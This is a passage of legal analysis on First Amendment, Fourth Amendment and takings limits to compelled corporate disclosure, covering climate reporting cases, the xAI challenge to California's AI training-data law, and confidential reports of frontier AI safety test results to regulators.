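1. Is the required statement commercial speech? If not, the court applies strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
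2. If the statement is commercial, is it purely factual and uncontroversial? If not, the court applies intermediate scrutiny. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.
3. If the statement is factual and uncontroversial, is the duty to publish it unjustified or unduly burdensome? If not, and if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest, the law survives Zauderer review.

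The number of fires would probably get the lenient test because it is a plain number that costs little to publish and could help buyers choose between bikes. The companies' views about trains concern public policy, so the state would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly lose. The middle item is the hardest to classify. It is about the product, but "enough" is a judgement, and a company could reasonably object to telling its own customers that its safety work is inadequate.

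The first question is difficult because the Supreme Court developed its idea of commercial speech for advertising. The core example is speech that only proposes a transaction, such as "Buy this bike for $900". In other cases, courts look at whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These factors don't fit a compulsory report well, because the company writes it to obey the law and would often make more money by saying nothing.

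The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, has therefore adopted a broader definition of commercial speech. Under its 2025 decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, about an Oregon drug-pricing law, speech can be commercial even if it is "not a clear fit" with the advertising tests, provided it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. The quotation comes from a friend-of-the-court brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI transparency laws.

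Courts also disagree about when to use Zauderer review. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a broad view, under which it applies to compelled commercial disclosures generally and intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that restrict commercial speech. Other courts use Zauderer review only for disclosure laws that meet its conditions, and intermediate scrutiny for the rest. A minority of judges would limit Zauderer review to laws that correct misleading advertising. Under that view, even a law requiring bike companies to publish the number of battery fires would not qualify unless the companies had been deceiving their customers. Some courts avoid the dispute by starting with intermediate scrutiny and upholding the law if it passes.

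### From Zauderer to NIFLA

Intermediate scrutiny comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him partly for not mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in leaving a fact out.

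Lower courts later applied this reasoning beyond misleading advertisements, for instance to labels that show which country meat comes from. They upheld most of these laws, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks. The court held that the requirement was an undue burden because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

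The Supreme Court made the lenient test harder to satisfy in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* review because the notice described the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

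Unlicensed centres had to disclose a fact about their own business, that they were unlicensed. The Court found this requirement unduly burdensome even if Zauderer review applied. California had not shown that people were confused about the centres' status, and a centre with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word government statement to those two words.

The Court also wrote that it did not question health and safety warnings that courts had long considered permissible, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. *NIFLA* therefore does not change the law on ordinary product labels, but it gives any company that opposes a disclosure law a reason to argue that the subject is controversial.

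### How the Ninth Circuit has drawn the line

The Ninth Circuit considered *NIFLA* the following year in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley required shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a trouser or shirt pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The phone industry argued that the danger was in dispute. The court upheld the notice under *Zauderer* review because, despite the scientific disagreement, the notice did not make retailers "take sides in a heated political controversy".

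Later panels applied "controversial" to scientific disputes as well as political ones. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to decisions against compulsory cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. In both, scientific debate about the risk was enough to make the warning controversial. These results are hard to reconcile fully with the Berkeley case. One difference is that Berkeley's notice described an existing federal guideline, whereas the cancer warnings presented a chemical as dangerous while major scientific bodies disagreed. A company can accurately report what a guideline recommends without agreeing with it.

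Two California laws failed in 2024 before a court reached the question of whether the required disclosures were controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit considered a law that made large social media companies report how they moderated content, using categories set by the state. The trial court had upheld the law under *Zauderer* review. The appeals court decided that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. But this law also made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", including hate speech, racism and misinformation. Even a company that had never defined hate speech would have had to reveal its position on it by answering the state's questions.

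*NetChoice v. Bonta* involved a law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and on how they would reduce them. The court again applied strict scrutiny, because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. To comply, a company would have had to decide which lawful material was harmful to children, a judgement about other people's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold see here a concern about censorship and editorial judgement that is separate from the political sensitivity in *X Corp.*

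They suggest that judges may be making an unstated distinction in all these cases. Courts seem more cautious about disclosures that portray a product as harmful or undercut the company's own message, and less cautious about those that just explain how the product works. As they acknowledge, no court has adopted this distinction as a rule, and the Berkeley notice doesn't fit it well, since no phone shop would choose to tell its customers about radiation. The distinction still explains the 2024 decisions quite well, and the Ninth Circuit drew a similar one more openly in November 2026.

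### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws in 2024. In August 2025, a federal trial judge refused to block either law, and the groups appealed.

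The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, by two votes to one on November 9, 2026. Because it was reviewing a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues, it decided only which side would probably win. It divided the emissions rules by who produces the emissions.

| What companies must publish | Test the court applied | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
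| Direct emissions, from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1) | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys (Scope 2) | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties (Scope 3) | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| A report on climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

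Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority that reports of the first two kinds of emissions are commercial speech, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The reports state facts about the company's own operations, and they bear on "capital transactions" because higher emissions may warn an investor of lower returns. She compared them to product warnings. Companies do not have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse California's climate policy, which distinguishes these reports from those in the 2024 cases.

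The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer review applied. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California offered three interests, two of which the court accepted as substantial: giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under similar mandatory reporting.

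The court rejected California's third claimed interest, which was preventing misleading speech. The state complained, for example, that companies used environmentally friendly branding while lobbying against climate laws. The court did not consider that inherently misleading, and the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. If Zauderer review applied only to laws meant to prevent deception, as some judges believe, California could not have relied on it here, but the state still won under intermediate scrutiny.

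The court reached the opposite result on third-party emissions. It held that reporting them was not tied closely enough to the company's own operations and transactions to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the requirement failed largely because the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify it. The court also found the link to investment decisions too weak, and California had submitted no relevant evidence that this kind of reporting reduces emissions.

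The choice of test affected the result. The business groups argued that California could estimate companies' emissions itself instead of making them report. The court rejected that argument for direct and purchased-energy emissions but accepted it for third-party emissions, treating state estimates as one of the less burdensome alternatives that the state should have used. Intermediate scrutiny leaves a legislature some room to choose the more effective of two methods, whereas under strict scrutiny a reasonable alternative can be enough to invalidate the law.

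SB 261 instead failed because its reports, though about the company itself, called for predictions and value judgements. A company would have had to forecast new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and assess how climate change should influence its business strategy. The court, as quoted by WilmerHale, viewed this as answering "a speculative and contested policy question". The law was not narrowly tailored, because California could encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

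At the January oral argument, California had tried to present these risk reports as neutral. According to Mondaq's *What's Next For SB 253 And SB 261?*, the state's lawyer said companies had to report what they were doing about climate change, not what they thought of climate policy. That distinction is fair for steps a company has already taken, but it works less well for forecasts, because a company cannot say how much a future carbon tax threatens its business without judging how likely the tax is.

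Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's summary, he reasoned that emissions data does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. He and the majority therefore disagreed about the direct and purchased-energy emissions figures, where the state's facts were strongest.

Even that part of SB 253 could still be struck down. The trial court must decide whether it can sever the rule on third-party emissions and leave the rest of the law in force. If it can't, the whole law could fall, although SB 253 has a clause saying that its other provisions should survive. According to National Law Review, the losing parties had until November 23 to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, unless the court extended the deadline. News outlets do not appear to have reported a petition by early December, but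 someone may have filed one.

### xAI v. Bonta

The first major test of an AI transparency law concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop them, but not the datasets themselves. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the rough number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

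xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. In its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that the law dictates both the content and the viewpoint of its speech and fails strict scrutiny. It also argued that the law would fail any test, because consumers care much more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training data. Only competitors would really benefit, by copying xAI's choices. The first half of this argument is a little awkward for the industry, since test results are information about how a model performs.

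Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in central California denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. His example was someone who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data before relying on the model's answers, and he saw nothing political in that question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his opinion.

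xAI had pointed to a passage in the legislative record about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as evidence that California wanted to influence what its models say. Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law's text. Nothing in the law, he found, suggested a plan to censor models or to steer their outputs.

Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would meet most of the conditions of Zauderer review. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead, because the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, and a duty to describe training data was even further from the test's original setting.

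Under that test, Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left open whether they would help consumers much in practice, and whether California had asked for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a likelihood. The law therefore stayed in force, though he did not find it constitutional. Under Zauderer review, by contrast, his provisional views about the summaries might have been almost enough to decide the free speech claim for the state.

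The company also claims that AB 2013 is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal rejected both claims at this stage, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says these claims threaten other transparency laws less than the free speech claim does.

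xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It again asked for strict scrutiny. In its reply brief in September, it added that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California answered that the summaries are factual product disclosures which help people compare systems and see where biases or limitations might come from. It said that xAI had not identified a single specific trade secret it would have to publish.

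Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, was one of several groups that filed briefs supporting California in July. It called AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and asked for Zauderer review. The analogy works reasonably well for a high-level summary. A drinks company can list sugar and caffeine on a can without revealing its recipe, and a developer can probably write "licensed news articles" without revealing which publishers it chose or how it filtered the text. The analogy weakens as more detail is required, and AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets without stating how precisely they must identify them.

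AI researchers and two policy organisations argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), the hidden problems they listed included benchmark contamination, where the training data contains questions from a test the model later takes. This can inflate the model's score, so even consumers who care only about performance, as xAI expects them to, would have a reason to ask about the data.

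Three judges heard the appeal on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited the circuit's recent decisions on drug pricing and climate disclosure. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The appeals court had not published a decision by November 28, and the trial court has paused proceedings until the appeal is over. AB 2013 remains in effect in the meantime.

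### Does useful information count as commercial speech?

The two general positions also divide mainly over Judge Forrest's question. Those who favour deference say that commercial speech is protected because buyers benefit from information. They argue that a law making companies publish facts serves the same purpose, and that a company that wants to hide those facts has little claim to protection.

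The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends speakers against governments, but its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* argues for a relaxed standard when a law spreads accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta* page). The Institute contends that governments should have "substantial leeway" to pass such laws (*Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

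There are also practical reasons for deference. Disclosure is usually the mildest way to regulate a product, and a state that cannot require it may restrict what people can buy instead. A company that has to publish a fact can also add its own explanation. And if every compulsory fact faced strict scrutiny, many familiar labels and financial reports would be at risk. Transformer warns that a ruling for xAI on appeal under strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law. That somewhat overstates the risk, because *NIFLA* expressly spared long-accepted health and safety warnings, but such a ruling would certainly invite more lawsuits.

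The opposing view, which Judge Bennett took on emissions, is that usefulness is too broad a basis for treating speech as commercial. Some investor or customer might want to know almost anything about a company, including how its directors vote or how much it spends on opposing trade unions. If usefulness made speech commercial, a state could require companies to disclose all of this under a lenient test.

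A government can also push an opinion by choosing which true facts companies must publish. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down a rule that made manufacturers disclose which of their products had not been found to be "conflict free". The minerals in those products might have financed armed groups in central Africa. Even an accurate disclosure could make a company announce on its own website that its products were morally tainted. Sceptics add that a government can publish the facts itself if it wants the public to have them, as the Supreme Court suggested in the fundraising case.

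The majority in *Sanchez* required more than usefulness. Many investors would like to see third-party emissions. Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers who burn its products, so those figures may be a better guide to its future than the emissions of its own refineries. The court still held that they were not commercial speech. It required facts about the company's own operations with a reasonably close link to a transaction, which partly answers Judge Forrest. How a company's directors vote would fail that test. Its spending against unions is a harder case, because the spending is part of the company's own conduct and some investors would pay attention to it.

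A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit must normally follow the court's earlier published decisions, so *Sanchez* will probably help California against xAI. Training data is more closely connected to a product than a whole company's emissions, and most of the twelve topics cover facts the developer already has. A larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still adopt Judge Bennett's view. California would then have to show that a training-data summary is more than useful to customers, and its case would depend mainly on the ingredient-label argument.

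## What limits a demand for a report that goes only to a regulator?

Developers must send California's internal-use summaries to OES in confidence, and nobody has to publish them. Because a regulator-only report like this doesn't make the company say anything to its customers, the free speech argument against it is usually weaker than xAI's argument against the training-data law. But courts disagree about why it is weaker, and under one line of reasoning in the Ninth Circuit, secrecy could weaken the state's position. A regulator that also wants the underlying files must respect attorney-client privilege and the constitutional limits on searches and on taking property.

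### Is speech law gentler when nothing is published?

The best authority for "yes" is a case brought by Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund that bought shares in public companies and then pressed their managers to raise the share price. Federal law requires investment managers with at least $100 million in securities to report their holdings every quarter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC must publish the reports unless it grants an exemption or confidential treatment. Full Value asked for both without giving the SEC the information it needed to judge the requests. The SEC refused in January 2010, and the fund sued.

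In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the fund's objection to disclosing its holdings to the SEC. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote for the court that the agency was the fund's "only audience" and that the law was not a disguised attempt to manipulate public debate. She compared the filing to an income tax return. The court asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to achieve a legitimate goal, a test that nearly any sensible reporting law would pass. It would not yet consider the objection to publication, because the SEC might still agree to keep the holdings secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

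Like a list of shareholdings, a score of "12 of 40" is a fact that a regulator needs for its work and that the company discloses to nobody else. The decision on shareholdings would be especially useful in defending a federal duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because companies often challenge federal agencies in court in Washington. But a list of shareholdings contains no opinions, so a developer could distinguish the case if a law required it to judge whether its own model was too dangerous.

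The Supreme Court was much stricter about a confidential filing in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities give the attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, generally people who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state was supposed to keep the lists private, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. The Court held that a disclosure rule can deter people from joining or supporting a group even if the public never sees the names. It applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a rule to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it.

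California failed the tailoring requirement. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state had little evidence that it used their donor lists to start investigations. It could have asked for a particular charity's list once it suspected fraud.

This case does not apply easily to technical reports. Judge Lucy Koh pointed out in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) that it concerned freedom of association. The Supreme Court did not treat the donor form as compelled speech. A result such as "12 of 40" identifies nobody, so reporting it does not deter people from joining a group. A developer might have a better argument if the report had to name volunteers who helped attack the model's safeguards. Legislators could still learn from California's defeat that an agency that collects reports should be able to show that it reads them.

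The Ninth Circuit has also rejected the idea that confidentiality exempts a report from the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court applied strict scrutiny to a requirement for confidential reports on risks to children because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. The content of a required report therefore seems to matter more than who reads it.

### Oregon's drug-price reports

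*Stolfi* is the Ninth Circuit's fullest discussion of reports to an agency, although the reports in that case were not regulator-only. Oregon passed a law in 2018 that covers prescription drugs costing at least $100 for a month's supply, or for a shorter course of treatment, if the price rose by 10% or more in the previous calendar year. The manufacturer must send a state agency:

- the drug's price, the increase, its introductory price and its price history over five years;
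- how long the drug has been on the market, and any generic version;
- the costs of making, marketing and distributing it, and of continuing safety research;
- research costs that public money paid for;
- sales revenue and profit, and the ten highest prices paid abroad;
- the factors that contributed to the increase, with supporting documents and anything else the company thinks relevant.

The agency publishes this information by default. It may withhold a trade secret unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. Oregon had never published any information that a company claimed as a trade secret.

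PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, sued in 2019. The trial judge treated the reports as commercial speech but found that the law failed intermediate scrutiny, mainly because Oregon had not shown that reporting would reduce drug prices. He struck down the entire reporting duty, although PhRMA's main argument addressed only the part about the reasons for price increases. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision 2–1 in August 2025.

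PhRMA wanted the court to treat a report to an agency like a warning label and apply strict scrutiny unless the speech was commercial. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only if the law made a company state a political or ideological opinion. Koh preferred Oregon's approach because she thought the advertising-based tests for commercial speech suited agency reports badly. Under PhRMA's approach, the detailed tax form that American charities have filed for decades would probably face strict scrutiny. A company might also get more protection from having to file one annual report than from having to put the same facts in every television advertisement.

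She did not adopt Oregon's approach, though, because the law survived either way. Her discussion is therefore a strong hint to later judges rather than a clear rule. Using PhRMA's approach, the majority found that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic facts about particular products on sale and gave buyers, including Oregon itself, information they could use in negotiations. The majority distinguished *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media case, because a drug company did not have to take a position on a contested political question. At the hearing, Oregon's lawyer had said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough to explain an increase.

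The court then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether Zauderer review would be enough. Oregon had a substantial interest in helping buyers who knew much less about drug costs than the sellers did. The majority considered it common sense that publishing the information would help them, so the state did not have to prove that prices would fall. The test also bars a state from asking for too much, but PhRMA's only objection on this point was that the law left out other companies in the supply chain. That objection failed because it would mean Oregon had asked for too little, which this part of the test does not bar.

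Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the free speech question. He accepted the duty to report prices, sales revenue and time on the market, but thought that reporting the reasons for a price increase could reveal a company's opinions about competitors, public anger and what drugs ought to cost. He wrote that a Ford dealer does not tell a customer about management's forecasts of tariffs. He would have applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to give reasons. He has a point about the text, since the regulation then in force required a narrative covering every major financial and nonfinancial factor, much more than the short list Oregon's lawyer had accepted.

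### Could secrecy make the speech problem worse?

The majority relied partly on the value of the reports to buyers. If the hypothetical developer tells OES in confidence that its model completed 12 of 40 attacks, buyers learn nothing. Under PhRMA's approach, a court might decide that this report was not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny, though it would apply a gentler test if the developer had to publish the same score. The problem is worst for a model the company uses only in-house, because the report could not inform any sale.

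That would be a perverse result, since a confidential report burdens the company less than a published one. Oregon's approach would avoid it, because a score is not a political opinion. Judge Bea's approach might avoid it too, because he looked at the content of the statement and wrote that commercial speech stays commercial in a government filing. Developers already publish many test results when they release a model, so a court could treat a score as the kind of information a seller gives customers. That argument would be harder to make for a confidential forecast of how a model might cause a catastrophe.

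The Supreme Court may settle some of this. PhRMA (2026) asked it to review the decision, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had extended intermediate scrutiny to every report containing "product-specific" information. xAI filed the *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which shows that at least one frontier developer expects the outcome to affect AI. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views. The petition was still pending in September. The government's answer could be awkward, because many federal agencies depend on reporting duties while the administration is attacking some state reporting duties.

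### Searches, subpoenas and the chance to object

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures protects companies too, but a demand for documents is much easier to justify than a police search. The Supreme Court explained why in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), after the Labor Department subpoenaed a newspaper publisher's records to check whether it was obeying wage and hour law. The publisher argued that the department first had to show that the law applied to it. The Court disagreed, noting that nobody had entered the publisher's offices and that the publisher could object in court before handing anything over. The department did not need probable cause to believe that anyone had broken the law.

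*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) involved a demand for new reports. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later told them to file detailed accounts of how they were complying. The Court upheld the demand. An agency may investigate on mere suspicion, it wrote, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. It set three conditions:

1. The inquiry must be within the agency's lawful authority.
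2. The demand must not be too indefinite.
3. The information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

Lawful authority is the condition most likely to help a frontier developer resist a demand. CAISI has no statutory authority, so it could not meet this condition however relevant its questions were. The FTC could meet it when investigating a misleading safety claim, and both scores and all 80 transcripts would clearly be relevant to whether the claim was true.

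A demand for "everything about AI safety since 2020" would be much easier to resist, because the company could not tell which documents it covered. Even then, a court might narrow the demand instead of cancelling it. The D.C. appeals court held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that some burden is to be expected, and that a company must show that compliance would unduly disrupt its normal business. A developer with billions in revenue could not show that for 80 transcripts, but it might if it had to read and redact the transcripts of every test it had run in three years.

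A company must normally have a chance to object to a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The police could still use an administrative subpoena, which an owner could ask a judge to cancel. They could guard the register in the meantime if they feared that the owner would alter it.

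A law that let inspectors walk into a developer's office, demand its test logs and fine it on the spot would therefore be open to legal challenge. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court in *Patel* noted that it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Frontier AI has only a few recent statutes and no general licensing system, so it would probably not qualify yet.

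Routine reports with a deadline raise fewer problems under *Patel* because the company knows about the duty in advance and can ask a court to block it. But under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withheld a report while it argued in court could owe up to $1 million for each day of delay if it lost. Unless a judge quickly suspended the duty, the developer might have to file the report first and argue afterwards.

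### Taking a state subpoena to federal court

A company that receives a state subpoena can usually challenge it in that state's courts. It may prefer a federal judge, especially if it thinks the state's attorney general is hostile. The Supreme Court made it easier for some recipients to bring their challenge in federal court in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* (2026).

First Choice is a group that opposes abortion and runs pregnancy centres in New Jersey. In 2023 the state's attorney general, who was investigating whether the group had misled donors and clients, demanded documents that included the identities of many donors. The group sued in federal court. The lower courts considered the suit premature because the attorney general could not punish the group for refusing unless a state court first ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because a demand for donors'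 names can deter people from giving as soon as it arrives, even before a state court enforces it.

The decision concerned access to federal court and did not establish that every such subpoena is unlawful. It would help a developer only if the demand itself caused a similar injury. A request for the results of 40 cyber tests does not obviously deter anyone from exercising a constitutional right. A developer would have a stronger case if an attorney general demanded its files soon after it had criticised him, or asked which advocacy groups it funded. A developer challenging an ordinary technical demand may still have to start in state court.

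### When does disclosure take a trade secret?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A trade secret can count as property, so a developer might claim compensation if the government revealed, for example, a new method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. Giving a secret to an agency is not normally a taking. Brown reasoned in the hedge fund's case that a secret keeps its value when the recipient has to protect it. A developer would have a serious claim if the government later published the secret or let a competitor benefit from it.

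The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before it could sell a pesticide. Congress changed the rules for that data twice, and the Supreme Court's conclusions depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
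|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | No rule on disclosure | No, because the EPA had promised nothing |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | The EPA could not disclose data that qualified as a trade secret | Yes, because disclosure would break an explicit promise |
| After the 1978 amendments | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply |

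The Court mainly considered whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy. A general federal law made it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not consider that a promise to the company. In the middle period, Monsanto could also have a claim if the EPA used its secret data to assess a competitor's pesticide, even if the agency did not publish the data. An AI regulator that had promised secrecy could face the same problem if it used one developer's secret test method to examine another developer's model.

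A successful claim usually leads to payment rather than a ban on disclosure. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the EPA because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation does little for a company that cares more about secrecy than money, but it allows a government to publish dangerous findings if it pays the company.

PhRMA made a similar claim in *Stolfi*, arguing that Oregon would take property every time it published a drug company's secret in the public interest. All three judges rejected this, but PhRMA's framing mattered a great deal. Oregon had not published any secrets, so PhRMA had to show that every possible publication would be a taking.

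The court weighed three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about a New York landmark: the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss, and the character of the government's action. None favoured PhRMA. Drug companies worked in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon's trade secret law had contained a public-interest exception since 1987. The loss would vary, because publishing part of a large dataset might leave most of its value intact. And the agency would publish a secret only after deciding that the public interest required it. Koh conceded that publishing a secret consisting of a single fact might destroy its value entirely, so a company could still win a challenge to a particular disclosure.

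PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review this part of the decision too. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), PhRMA asks whether companies in highly regulated industries "categorically" lack reasonable expectations about their secrets. That wording goes further than the Ninth Circuit, which said that expectations would depend on the secret and on how the government had treated similar information before.

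Cigarette companies had more success in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required them to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the law was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges did not agree on a majority opinion. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and no earlier law had required them to give up brand-by-brand lists that a state could publish. Massachusetts argued that the companies, like Monsanto, received the right to sell their product in return. The lead opinion did not accept that permission to keep selling a lawful product was the kind of special benefit Monsanto had received.

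*Stolfi* and *Reilly* are difficult to reconcile on this last point. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit treated access to Oregon's drug market as a benefit in exchange for the reports. A frontier developer would cite *Reilly* and argue that it was selling models long before any state required reports. That argument gets weaker with time, because a company that develops a test method in 2027 will know that California, New York and Illinois have disclosure laws, though it can still rely on whatever confidentiality those laws promise.

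The developer also has to show that it has a trade secret. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that this is easier for specific instructions or a recipe than for general information. A competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model from a result of "12 of 40", but it might learn a lot from the exact prompts and software tools that got the model from 3 completed tasks to 12.

### Why a corporation cannot plead the Fifth

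The Fifth Amendment also says that nobody has to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have this right. It reasoned that the right belongs to individuals, and that a state which creates a corporation and grants it special powers may inspect its records to see whether it has abused those powers. The rule also has a practical basis, because most evidence of corporate crime is in the company's own files, and a right to withhold them would make many laws very hard to enforce.

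An employee cannot avoid this by objecting personally. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the person in charge of a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him. Prosecutors may not tell a jury that he handed them over, but they can use the contents. He can still refuse to give oral testimony that might incriminate him.

If an engineer at the hypothetical developer secretly deleted the test with safeguards off from a federal report, she might have committed a crime. The developer would still have to produce the logs, and she might have to fetch them, but she could refuse to tell an investigator why she deleted the test. A company has somewhat more protection in the European Union than in the United States, because the Commission cannot make it admit that it broke the law.

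### What privilege covers when lawyers direct the testing

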